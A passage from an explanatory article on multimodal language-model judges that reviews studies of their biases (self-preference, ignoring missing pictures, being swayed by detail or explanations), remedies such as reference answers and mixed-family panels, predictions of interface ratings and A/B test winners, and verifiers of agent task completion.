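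The calculation has two steps. The first puts all judges on the same scale, so that a generous judge and a strict one become comparable. The second takes one model's captions and asks how far each judge's rating of them lies from the average of all 12 judges:

self-preference = (own rating − average rating by all judges) / standard deviation of those ratings

A score of 0 means that a judge rates its own captions the same as the judges do on average, and a score of 1 means that it rates them one standard deviation higher. Good captions raise the ratings from all judges, so caption quality does not affect the score. All 12 models scored above 0, with and without references. The table shows five of them.

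| Judge | With reference captions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |

References reduced the bias of some judges and increased that of others, so they are not a dependable remedy for it.

With 12 judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, which InternVL2.5-8B nearly reached. The score shows how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds, so even a small difference produces a high score if the other 11 agree closely. One caption gives an idea of the effect in points. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some pieces of wood as beehives and invented a beekeeper. Most judges rated this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks, above its average of 0.76 out of 1 for its own captions.

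Koyama and colleagues suggest that a model overrates wording it would have been likely to produce itself. This could also explain why models with shared parts or training data favored each other. Among four models built on Qwen, 9 of the 12 ratings of one another's captions were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favored two later models whose developers had reused parts of its training pipeline.

Studies of whether text judges favor their own answers have had mixed results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, but Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, found no strong pattern of self-preference among recent judges. A shop choosing between two models to write its product descriptions can still avoid the risk of self-preference by using a judge from a third model family.

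### Missing and mismatched pictures

A judge of answers about images has to combine the question, the picture and the response. Lee and colleagues tested whether judges use all three. They collected 1,804 samples based on 29 existing benchmarks, with questions written to be unanswerable without the picture. Twenty-six models scored each response from 1 to 10, first with the original input and then after one of nine changes to it.

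| Change | Correct reaction |
|---|---|
| Black image in place of the picture | Lower score |
| Empty question | Lower score |
| Black image and empty question | Lower score |
| Question from another sample | Lower score |
| Picture from another sample | Lower score |
| Description of the picture added to the question | Same score |
| Unrelated picture added to a text-only question | Same score |
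| Picture rotated, recolored or slightly degraded | Same score |
| Keywords or the question printed on the picture | Same score |

For the first five changes, Lee and colleagues calculate **Bias-Deviation**, the share of the possible drop in score that the judge actually made. With *y* as the original score and *ŷ* as the score after the change, it is the average over all samples of

max(*y* − *ŷ*, 0) / (*y* − 1)

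Samples with an original score of 1 are left out because their score cannot fall. For the other four changes, they calculate **Bias-Conformity**, which measures how stable the score stays:

1 − |*y* − *ŷ*| / max(*y* − 1, 10 − *y*)

Bias-Deviation and Bias-Conformity both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose a judge gives a response 9, then 8 after the picture is blacked out. The score fell by one point out of a possible eight, so Bias-Deviation is 1/8, or 0.125. If the picture had only been rotated, the same drop would give a Bias-Conformity of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

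The table shows Bias-Deviation for some of the models, and the last column averages all nine tests.

| Judge | Black image | Empty question | Both | Wrong question | Wrong picture | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without reasoning | 0.336 | 0.266 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.738 |
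| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.373 | 0.989 | 0.250 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.317 | 0.547 | 0.976 | 0.516 | 0.679 |

On the black-image test, GPT-5.1 scored 0.192, which is equivalent to lowering a response's rating from 9 to about 7.5. That is still a good rating for an answer nobody could check. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.912, equivalent to lowering the same rating to 1.7.

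Nearly all judges reacted to a wrong question, which they could detect by comparing two pieces of text, but many reacted far less to a wrong picture. In one case, the question required adding up figures from a 1970s financial report, which the researchers replaced with a photo of elephants. The judge identified the photo as unrelated but still assessed the response on whether its reasoning was consistent, even though the figures were missing.

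Neither a larger model nor training as a judge reliably solved the problem. LLaVA-Critic, a model trained to assess other models, did slightly worse overall at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped, but Qwen3-VL-8B did worse with reasoning.

The overall averages overstate how well weak judges do. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 on the first five tests and 1 on the other four, for an average of 0.44. GPT-5.1's average of 0.616 is closer to 0.44 than to Gemini 3 Pro's 0.869.

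A judge without a picture should arguably refuse to score, but the test did not allow this, so Lee and colleagues repeated it with three judges that could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B used this option in nearly half of the cases with missing input, but the scores they did give were as unreliable as before. LLaVA-Critic-7B seldom used the option. A team can still add the option to its prompt, since it catches some of these cases and takes almost no effort.

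### Preferring the fuller answer

Zou and colleagues describe a related problem that occurs without any tampering with the input. In one example, a model judges two answers to a question about the name of a park in a picture. The first answer is that the picture doesn't show the name, which is correct. The second gives a name and falsely adds that it is carved on a bench. The model chooses the second answer, even though it replies that the name is not visible when asked the question directly.

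They call this **informativeness bias**, a preference for the more detailed answer even when the picture contradicts it. To measure it, they showed GPT-4o each pair of answers without the picture and had it pick the more informative one. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer. The bias is the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two groups.

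In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4o chose the answer people preferred in 85.3% of pairs when that answer was the more detailed one and in 26.3% when it was the less detailed one, a bias of 59 percentage points. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the extra detail misled the model in the second group, even if those pairs were harder. The bias was 41 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60 for LLaVA-1.6-34B.

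The overall accuracy hides this, because the fuller answer is the wrong choice in only 32% of the pairs:

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% ≈ 66%

If the two groups were the same size, accuracy would fall to about 56%. A team's own material could easily be split this evenly, for example if one of its models tends to invent details.

The bias also explains why GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% without the image. The model can judge the amount of detail from the text alone.

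Length accounts for part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59 to 45 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 41 to 34. Telling a judge to ignore length, or trimming the answers to similar lengths, would leave most of the bias.

### Explanations that make wrong answers acceptable

Many models now explain their answers, and a judge often sees the explanation too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how these explanations affect the verdict, using a benchmark called JUPE. GPT-5.4 mini supplied answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to invent things. Of these answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. Fourteen judges then accepted or rejected each one without a reference answer.

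The judges saw the same picture, question and answer each time, with no explanation, a short justification written after the answer, or the step-by-step reasoning that had led to it.

| | No explanation | Short justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

With an explanation, judges rejected fewer right answers but also far fewer wrong ones, and they accepted 70% of the wrong answers. These effects nearly cancel out in overall accuracy, which fell from 58.3% to between 56% and 57%, so a team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that its judge was accepting more wrong answers.

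There are two ways a judge can come to reject fewer wrong answers. It can become worse at telling right from wrong, or it can become readier to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has a measure for each:

*d*′ = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(right answers rejected)]

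Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, *d*′, is the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it is 0 when the judge rejects both equally often. The second, *c*, is the threshold for acceptance, and a lower value means the judge accepts more easily.

In the table's average rates, adding a short justification moves the threshold a long way but barely changes the ability to discriminate. Without an explanation, the two values of *z* are −0.19 and −0.73, so *d*′ is about 0.5 and *c* is −0.46. With a short justification, they are −0.53 and −1.15, so *d*′ is about 0.6 and *c* is −0.84.

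Cai and colleagues got the same result when they calculated both measures separately for each judge. On average, *c* fell by 0.39 with a justification and 0.45 with step-by-step reasoning. The average change in *d*′ was under 0.1 and could have been due to chance.

The content of the explanation matters. Empty phrases unrelated to the question made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. Explanations by Gemini 3 Flash lowered the rejection of wrong answers by almost the same amount as those by GPT-5.4 mini, so the effect doesn't depend on which of the two wrote them.

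Adding an explanation to a wrong answer affected open models most. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 41% of wrong answers without an explanation and 18% with one, while GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 35% to 27%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without, but on a second set of questions explanations misled Luna too.

If only the answer matters, a team can remove the explanation before judging. This makes the judge stricter with right answers as well as wrong ones, but no better at telling them apart. Laskar and colleagues found that two Qwen3-VL models judged slightly less accurately when they did not have to give reasons for their own verdicts.

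### Which remedies work

Good evidence supports using reference answers to make judges less lenient. In Noe and colleagues' study, reference answers raised the share of unsafe replies that the Gemini judge caught from 32% to 48%. Gemini also flagged more safe replies, but the share of its flags that were correct barely changed, from 58% to 56%. GPT-4o caught 70% of unsafe replies, up from 34%, but its share of correct flags fell from 45% to 30%. It had begun to mark down safe replies, such as a plain "no", because they were much shorter than the reference. Both judges' agreement with people (kappa) rose from 0.20–0.30 to 0.45–0.55, still below the 0.68 between the two human raters.

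A judge without a reference answer can first answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference. Zou and colleagues found that this made GPT-4o somewhat better at rejecting detailed but wrong answers, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1% because it also rejected correct details that its own answer had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than two points.

A modified version, Zou and colleagues' BIRCH, worked better. The judge first corrects both candidate answers against the picture and merges them into one reference, which covers every detail either answer mentions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, and all eight models they tested improved on both benchmarks. The method takes about twice as long and doesn't remove the bias. GPT-4o was still right in only 45% of the pairs where the fuller answer was the wrong choice.

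The evidence for caution prompts is weaker. Cai and colleagues tested two prompts on ten judges. When told to accept an answer only if they were sure, the judges rejected 25% more wrong answers than they did with no remedy. They rejected 13% more when told to answer the question themselves before judging. The researchers tested these prompts only on explanations written to persuade, so the gains may differ for ordinary ones. The gains also varied by model, with the caution prompt raising Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 23 points and lowering InternVL3.5-8B's by one.

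Lee and colleagues tried a more specific instruction, telling the judge to inspect the question, picture and response in turn before scoring. This raised the average across nine tests from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but hardly changed it for LLaVA-Critic-7B. The judges reacted more to missing and mismatched input, but their scores became less stable under harmless changes.

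Panels of judges from different model families are an effective way to reduce self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, weighting each so that the panel's scores followed human ratings. On their measure, InternVL2.5-8B favored its own captions by 3.03, while the panel favored them by 0.34. For the captions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not on the panel, the figure fell from 1.84 to 0.18. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone did on one set of captions and slightly less well on another.

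A small panel is enough. In tests on text, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge helped most and that judges beyond the third added little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) explains that models tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority verdict was no better, or only marginally better, than its best member's.

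Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can reduce leniency. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a panel of models from five families on text and code. The panel clearly reduced self-preference for four of its five members on a coding benchmark, but not on a test of following instructions. Judges from different families often marked the same unmet criteria as met, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the panel makes.

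## Rating interface designs from screenshots

A team can have a model score a screenshot or compare it with another, just as it would with product photos. The model predicts either what people would say about the design or which of two versions would work better. The online shop asked for such a prediction when it sent a model its two checkout pages. Developers of design software now do this in bulk. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) tests changes to an agent that creates interfaces by having a language-model evaluator compare 1,255 pairs of designs for each setting.

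### Expert opinion, users' ratings and behavior

A "better" design can mean three different things, and a model may predict one of them well and another badly.

| What the model predicts | Typical question | Source of the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Which page has the better design? | Designers or developers who review both versions |
| Users' ratings | How easy to use does this page look, from 1 to 7? | Paid online participants who see a screenshot |
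| Measured behavior | Which page leads more visitors to buy? | An A/B test, a live experiment that shows two versions of a page to randomly divided visitors |

Designers might prefer the shop's page B for its tidy layout, while customers trust page A more and buy equally often from both. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge 100 pairs of web pages that users of a public comparison site had already judged. The experts agreed with the users in 53% of pairs, or 77% with ties left out. They agreed with each other in 65%, or 91% without ties, so disagreement among the experts explains only part of their disagreement with users.

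### Picking the winner of an A/B test

WiserUI-Bench, which Jeon and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether models can predict behavior. It contains 300 pairs of screenshots with winners from real A/B tests. The model has to choose the version more likely to lead users to the intended action, and it sees each pair in both orders. Bougie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptUI*, report four measures for a range of models:

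- **First accuracy** is the share of pairs the model gets right when the winner comes first.
- **Second accuracy** is the share it gets right when the winner comes second.
- **Average accuracy** is the mean of these two figures.
- **Consistent accuracy** is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders.

| Model | First | Second | Average | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
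| o1 | 16.6% | 97.8% | 57.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5 | 33.9% | 89.8% | 61.9% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 84.6% | 56.3% | 26.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-38B | 55.7% | 60.0% | 57.8% | 34.6% |

GPT-5's average accuracy of 62% looks clearly better than guessing, but its consistent accuracy of 31% is close to the 25% chance of guessing right twice. The published figures are enough to calculate the results for the other pairs.

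| GPT-5, % of pairs | Right with winner second | Wrong with winner second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with winner first | 31.1 | 2.8 | 33.9 |
| Wrong with winner first | 58.7 | 7.4 | 66.1 |
| Total | 89.8 | 10.2 | 100 |

In 58.7% of pairs, GPT-5 chose the second screenshot in both orders. Each of these pairs counts as half right in the average, because one answer is right and the other is wrong. About half of GPT-5's 62% therefore comes from pairs where its choice depended on the order of the screenshots rather than on the designs.

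The consistent verdicts are more useful. GPT-5 chose the same design in both orders in 38.5% of pairs, and it was right in 81% of those. A team could act on these verdicts and treat the others as undecided. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only 66% of its consistent verdicts, so this accuracy is worth checking for each model.

A debate between several model agents made GPT-5's choices more consistent but didn't make it better at telling the designs apart. Its consistent accuracy rose to 40.6%, while its average accuracy stayed at 61.7%. With the debate, GPT-5 consistently chose the same design in 58% of pairs, but was right in only 70% of those pairs.

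The benchmark also includes experts' reasons why each winner did better. When o1 already knew the winner and could explain the result freely, it gave at least one of the experts' reasons for 78% of pairs. But it picked the winner correctly in both presentation orders for only 16% of pairs. A model's sensible explanation of why one page should sell more is therefore weak evidence that it will.

WiserUI-Bench contains only tests in which one design won, so it does not show whether a model can recognize a change that has no effect. A shop would also need to know when a redesign makes no difference, since it would still cost money.

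### Predicting users' ratings

Luera, Rossi and colleagues (*MLLM as a UI Judge*, 2025) asked 500 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate 30 screens such as landing pages, receipts and catalogs. Participants rated nine statements, including "The UI looks easy to use", from 1 to 7. The researchers dropped rushed, incomplete and duplicate responses, as well as screens not made by professionals, which left 9,296 responses. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 11B each rate the same statements ten times, and took the median.

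The overall averages were close, at 6.10 for people, 6.08 for Claude, 5.98 for Llama and 5.75 for GPT-4o. But people liked nearly everything, and their averages for the nine statements ranged only from 5.81 to 6.34. A program that always answered 6 would have come within 0.35 points of people's average on every statement, which none of the three models did.

A better test is whether the model can tell which screens people liked more. The table shows some of the results. It gives Pearson correlations between Claude's scores and people's, and the last two columns show how often each model chose the screen with the higher human average.

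| Statement | People's average | Claude's average | Claude's correlation | Claude, pairs right | GPT-4o, pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 5.82 | 5.10 | 0.85 | 78.5% | 75.1% |
| Aesthetically pleasing | 5.92 | 5.87 | 0.62 | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| Trustworthy | 6.34 | 6.42 | 0.10 | 61.8% | 58.9% |
| Comfortable | 6.27 | 6.17 | −0.12 | 47.8% | 51.4% |
| Easy to use | 6.21 | 6.89 | −0.05 | 47.0% | 51.0% |
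| All nine | 6.10 | 6.08 | 0.69 | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Claude's average comfort rating was almost the same as people's, but it could not tell which screens people found more comfortable. Its interest ratings were too low, but they ranked the screens in nearly the same order as people's ratings did.

The overall correlation of 0.69 is misleading, because only one of the nine statements had a higher correlation on its own. The overall figure pools all nine statements, and both people and models scored designs lower on "interesting" than on "trustworthy", which raises the correlation even if a model cannot tell one design from another.

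Ease of use matters most to the shop, which wants to know which checkout page a first-time customer would find easier. The models did no better than chance on ease of use. Luera and colleagues suggest that it depends on a person's technical skills, which a screenshot doesn't show. The participants also rated the screens without using them, so even a perfect prediction of their ratings would not show whether customers can complete an order.

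The models were more accurate when people rated one design clearly above the other. When two designs had nearly equal average human ratings, all three models were right little more than half the time. When the ratings were furthest apart, GPT-4o was right about 90% of the time and Claude about 93%, but Llama only about 60%. GPT-4o and Claude are therefore useful for throwing out a weak design early, but not for choosing between two good ones.

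Some of the close pairs may have no right answer. Each screen received roughly 390 human responses, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a difference of less than about 0.15 between two averages could be due to chance. The researchers also inferred people's preferences from their scores instead of asking them to compare screens directly, and the two methods can give different results. In a study of images, *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* found that rankings based on eight experts' scores agreed poorly with the same experts' direct comparisons.

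People's first impressions are also fairly cheap to collect. Luera and colleagues paid $75, before taxes and fees, for 500 ratings of a screen. At that rate, 500 ratings of each of the shop's two pages would cost about $150.

### Ratings that cluster too tightly

A model that predicts the average rating correctly may still miss how much people differ. In *Chart-to-Experience*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 216 people rate 36 charts about house prices, COVID-19 and global warming on seven qualities, such as interest and trustworthiness. They then wrote 216 personas and prompted the three models from the interface study to predict how each persona would rate the charts.

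People's ratings on the seven-point scale had standard deviations of 1.63 to 2.20, compared with 0.45 to 1.22 for the models' ratings. If ratings followed a bell curve around 5, about a third of people would rate the chart below 4 with a standard deviation of 2, but fewer than a tenth would with a standard deviation of 0.7. A team that relied on the model would conclude that very few people disliked the chart.

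The models did better at comparing charts. GPT-4o chose the chart with the higher average human rating in 70% of pairs and Claude in 69%, while Llama was close to chance at 52%. As with the interfaces, GPT-4o and Claude were most accurate when the two average ratings were far apart. The exceptions came mainly from two charts that the models overrated for their "vivid color scheme" and "visual complexity". Most people found these charts hard to read or unpleasant, and some called them "chaotic".

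Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, also found that GPT-4V's ratings covered a narrower range than people's. In one study they repeated, people's ratings of how well a line fitted some data were mostly between 45 and 90 out of 100, while GPT-4V's were mostly between 70 and 85. They also gave the model 24 profiles based on the participants in another study, varying age, gender, identity and education, but these hardly changed its ratings. Raising the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, did not reproduce the differences between people either.

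GPT-4V's ratings also depended on how many images it was shown at once. It could give three charts identical ratings when shown them separately, but distinguished them clearly when shown them together. This is another reason to put competing designs in the same prompt, as long as the team also varies their order.

Shao and colleagues then repeated six experiments from five published papers and asked five experts how confident they were about the results beforehand. GPT-4V tended to match people better where the experts were more confident. This limits its value, because a team least needs a simulated study when experts are already confident of the answer.

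Adding knowledge to the prompt can change the model's rating, but someone has to know what to add. People in one of the original studies found charts that show values as areas good for comparing totals, while GPT-4V rated such a chart poorly. The researchers then told it to look at the size of the larger block that contains the smaller ones, and it gave the chart its highest confidence rating. They already knew what people had said about the chart, but a team with a new design would not have that information.

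### Predicting expert opinion

Designers' ratings are expensive, so Wu, Peng and colleagues made most of their training data by damaging web pages. Their model, *UIClip* (2024), scores a screenshot on its design quality and how well it matches a written description. They visited nearly 300,000 pages and used small programs to swap colors, change text sizes, reduce contrast or disturb the spacing and layout, which produced 2.3 million examples that no one had to rate. The model learned to score the original above the damaged version, on the assumption that a random change rarely improves a page.

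Training on damaged copies does not teach a model to compare two unrelated designs, and the copies may not contain the mistakes that real designers make. Wu and colleagues therefore collected about 1,200 ratings from professional designers and used them for further training and for testing.

The general models in Bougie and colleagues' tests predicted these designers' preferences poorly. GPT-5 was right in 55.4% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 53.7%. The best version of UIClip reached 75.1%, although it builds on CLIP, a much older and smaller model. The version trained partly on designers' ratings did slightly worse, at 73.9%. Training on interfaces evidently matters more for this task than general ability. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also reports gains from specialized training that used task-specific rewards and penalized overthinking.

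Li and colleagues tested a broader kind of expert judgment. Their benchmark has 654 pairs of working web pages that models built from requests such as "build a book review page". Experts with software engineering backgrounds judged each pair using a tree of yes-or-no checks on whether each page did what the user wanted, how it looked and how it behaved in use.

GPT-4.1 did best, matching the experts' verdicts in 70.3% of pairs, compared with 84.6% for a human judge. It had each page's source code as well as a screenshot, and the code mattered far more.

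| Judge, comparing pairs | Screenshots only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 69.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.5% | 67.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

A first screenshot cannot show what happens after a click, but the code gives some indication of it. A design team with only mockups will therefore probably get results closer to those in the first column.

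Detailed criteria made little difference when models compared two pages, and some reasoning models did better without them. When models scored one page at a time, yes-or-no checks worked much better than five-point scales. The models also had a position bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order. When GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders without criteria, it chose whichever page came second both times in 15.8% of pairs, and whichever came first both times in 0.9%. Pairs with inconsistent verdicts were no more likely than other pairs to be ties, so the bias was not limited to equally good pages.

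Letting an agent operate the pages did not solve the problem. One model planned the checks, another carried them out in a browser and a third summarized the results, but the verdict matched the experts in only 60.6% of pairs. To find out why, the researchers used 502 single checks, such as whether a given feature works. The browser agent missed 30% of the working features, often because it could not operate the page. GPT-4.1, which read the code instead, missed only 10% but passed more features that did not work, and both were 75% accurate.

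Judges could also be too literal. One checklist required a row of rating stars labeled "Demonstration", and the page had one labeled "Presentation". Humans accepted it as equivalent, which the instructions allowed, but both the model and the agent rejected it.

### PerceptUI, a model trained on individual answers

Most of these judges predict one answer for everybody. PerceptUI, which Bougie and colleagues released in June 2026, predicts how a particular person would answer a question about a screenshot. One of their examples is a car display with a lane-keeping diagram and a steering-wheel symbol. The question is whether the driver should take their hands off the wheel or put them on it, and the driver can also answer "not sure". The method has four steps:

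1. **Summaries.** The model receives the screenshot, the question, the possible answers and a profile of the driver. It writes down what on the screen bears on the question, then which parts of the profile do. Here the profile describes a regular driver who uses adaptive cruise control about once a month.
2. **Contrasted reasons.** A larger "teacher" model, GPT-5.5, also sees the answer the driver really gave, which was to put hands on the wheel. It explains why this answer suits the driver and the screen, and why each of the others suits them less.
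3. **Training.** A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to produce the reasons and then the answer without seeing the driver's choice.
4. **Prompt revision.** The trained model answers a separate set of questions. GPT-5.5 compares its answers with people's, looks for recurring mistakes and rewrites the prompt. A further check rejects prompts that give away answers or contain rules for a particular dataset. After 24 rounds, the researchers keep the prompt with the smallest error.

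The reasons in step 2 are a model's guesses after the fact, since nobody asked the driver to explain. The researchers warn against treating these guesses as the real causes of people's answers.

PerceptUI beat the general models by a wide margin.

| Test | Best general model | PerceptUI |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of an A/B test, average accuracy | 63.0% | 74.3% |
| Designers' preference between two screens | 55.4% | 79.3% |
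| Person's exact rating of a website's looks, from 1 to 9 | 29.5% | 43.5% |
| Person's exact ratings of a website's familiarity, trustworthiness and other qualities | 39.8% | 56.3% |

The general models had no training on these datasets, so the comparison favors PerceptUI. On the designers' preferences, PerceptUI beat the specially trained UIClip by only four percentage points. That would be about eight pairs if the researchers used UIClip's original test set of 201 pairs.

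Profiles made predictions of how people rate websites' looks more accurate. A model trained on the same data without profiles was right 30.4% of the time, while PerceptUI was right 35.5% of the time with one generic profile for everyone and 43.5% with each participant's own. The first two tests in the table don't use profiles, so the gains there must come from the training and the prompt.

The researchers looked at profiles more closely in UXCar, a survey of about 500 people with 30 questions about car displays.

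| Profile in the prompt | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Another participant's | 52.1% |
| One generic profile for all | 54.1% |
| The participant's own | 62.2% |

A profile helped substantially only when it described the person who had answered. This fits the chart studies, in which models given profiles still varied less in their ratings than people did. If a shop invents a customer profile, such as "Maria, 34, a busy mother of two", it probably won't bring the model's answers closer to those of its real customers.

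A profile's contents also matter. The driver's profile apparently mentioned a "neutral / noncommittal tendency", which describes how he answers questions. That detail could help the model predict "not sure" without understanding the display, and a team would rarely know it about its customers.

The training method added less. On UXCar, the model scored 56.7% when trained on answers alone, 58.0% with reasons for the chosen answer added, and 60.4% with reasons against the other answers added as well. Revising the prompt raised the score to 62.2%. Another version, without contrasted reasons, scored 31.4%, below the 39.6% from always giving the most common answer. Something else probably went wrong with that version, so comparing against it overstates the value of the reasons.

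Some of the published figures also conflict. A second table puts training on answers alone at 48.9%, not 56.7%. On the A/B tests, PerceptUI was reportedly right in 62.1% of pairs with the winner first and 86.4% with the winner second. It was therefore wrong in 37.9% and 13.6%. Even if these errors never fell on the same pair, it would be right in both orders in at least

100% − 37.9% − 13.6% = 48.5%

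of pairs. The reported consistent accuracy is 44.3%, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

All four PerceptUI researchers work for Woven by Toyota, a Toyota subsidiary that could use the tool on its own car displays, and the UXCar data are not public, so an independent test would be valuable. In a test of written design critiques, PerceptUI scored 0.54 for quality, compared with 0.75 for human designers and 0.37 for the best general model, despite the abstract's claim of "human-level realism". *UXBench* (2026) offers a more practical test, in which models inspect a running page and their reports are judged by whether they help to repair it.

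PerceptUI's researchers estimate that, once trained, it costs $0.07 to $0.25 to answer five questions about one screen with 20 profiles, compared with just over $1 for a leading general model. Preparing it costs $200 to $500, not counting the human answers it needs for training. The researchers recommend it for early screening, with real users making the final check.

### Predicting the spread of answers

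Disagreement among people, such as the designers in Gao and colleagues' study, limits how well any judge can do. How much people disagree depends partly on how researchers ask the question. In Li and colleagues' trials, two experts agreed on 65% of pairs without a checklist and 92% with one. GPT-4.1's 70% is slightly above the first figure and well below the second, although the pairs were not the same.

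A checklist raises agreement partly by narrowing the question. People can agree on whether a page has a working search box and still disagree on whether they like the page. A team that wants to know what customers like also needs to know where they disagree, and can try to predict that with a model.

Suppose the shop asks 100 customers whether a delivery message is clear. Fifty answer "yes", 30 "no" and 20 "not sure". One model predicts "yes" for everyone and is right 50% of the time. Another gives the three answers in the right proportions but assigns them to customers at random, so it is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time on average. The first model is more accurate, but only the second model's answers show that half of the customers did not find the message clear.

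**Jensen–Shannon divergence** measures how far a predicted spread of answers *Q* is from people's actual spread *P*:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p* / *m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q* / *m*)

Here *p* is the share of people who gave an answer, *q* is the share of predictions for that answer, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*. The sums run over all the answers, and terms with a share of zero count as zero. The divergence is 0 when the spreads are identical. In the example, it is 0 for the second model and about 0.22 for the first.

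PerceptUI predicts a spread of answers by answering the question once for each of many profiles and averaging the probabilities for each answer. This worked better than counting only the most likely answer for each profile, which discards the model's uncertainty. On UXCar, the divergence was 0.039 with participants' own profiles and 0.074 with none. Adding profiles improved the prediction, but the gains became small after about 64. The model was still slightly overconfident when it gave an answer a very high probability.

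A spread is the better goal for questions about how a design comes across, because it shows a team how many customers might misread a message or dislike a page. It is less useful for deciding which page to launch, because the shop then needs to know which one sells more. Checking a spread also takes more human answers. If 20% of customers would choose an option, it could easily get none or four of 10 answers, but it will nearly always get between 12 and 28 of 100.

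## Deciding whether an agent completed a task on screen

People can reasonably disagree about which checkout page is better, but whether an agent bought the socks is mostly a question of fact. Each run still has to be checked, and an evaluation can produce thousands. A team that cannot watch them all can use a verifier, which can be a program that looks for a particular result, such as a new order in the shop's database, or a model judge that reads the trajectory.

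### What hand-written checks miss

The programs that benchmarks use to judge agents seldom pass a failed run, but they miss many valid solutions. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs from four agents on five benchmarks. Six experts marked the runs as successes or failures, and where two experts marked the same runs, they agreed on 89.3%. The benchmarks' own programs had a precision of 83.8%, so about one in six of their passes was wrong. Their recall was only 55.9%, so they failed nearly half of the runs that the experts passed.

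One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the program checking the answer accepted only the name on its own.

Model judges tend to err in the other direction. Of the 12 that Lù and colleagues tested, GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, with a recall of 83.1%. The table shows how these errors changed four agents' success rates on WebArena, a benchmark with copies of sites such as a shop and a forum.

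| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge and the programs both put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, although the experts found GPT-4o more successful by nine points.

Programs also take time to write, and they break when a website changes. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older benchmark based on real websites, and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated recorded solutions.

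### How much of the run the judge sees

The simplest method shows the judge only one screenshot, the last. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V this screenshot along with the instruction and the list of actions. Adding earlier screenshots did not help in their first trials, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly.

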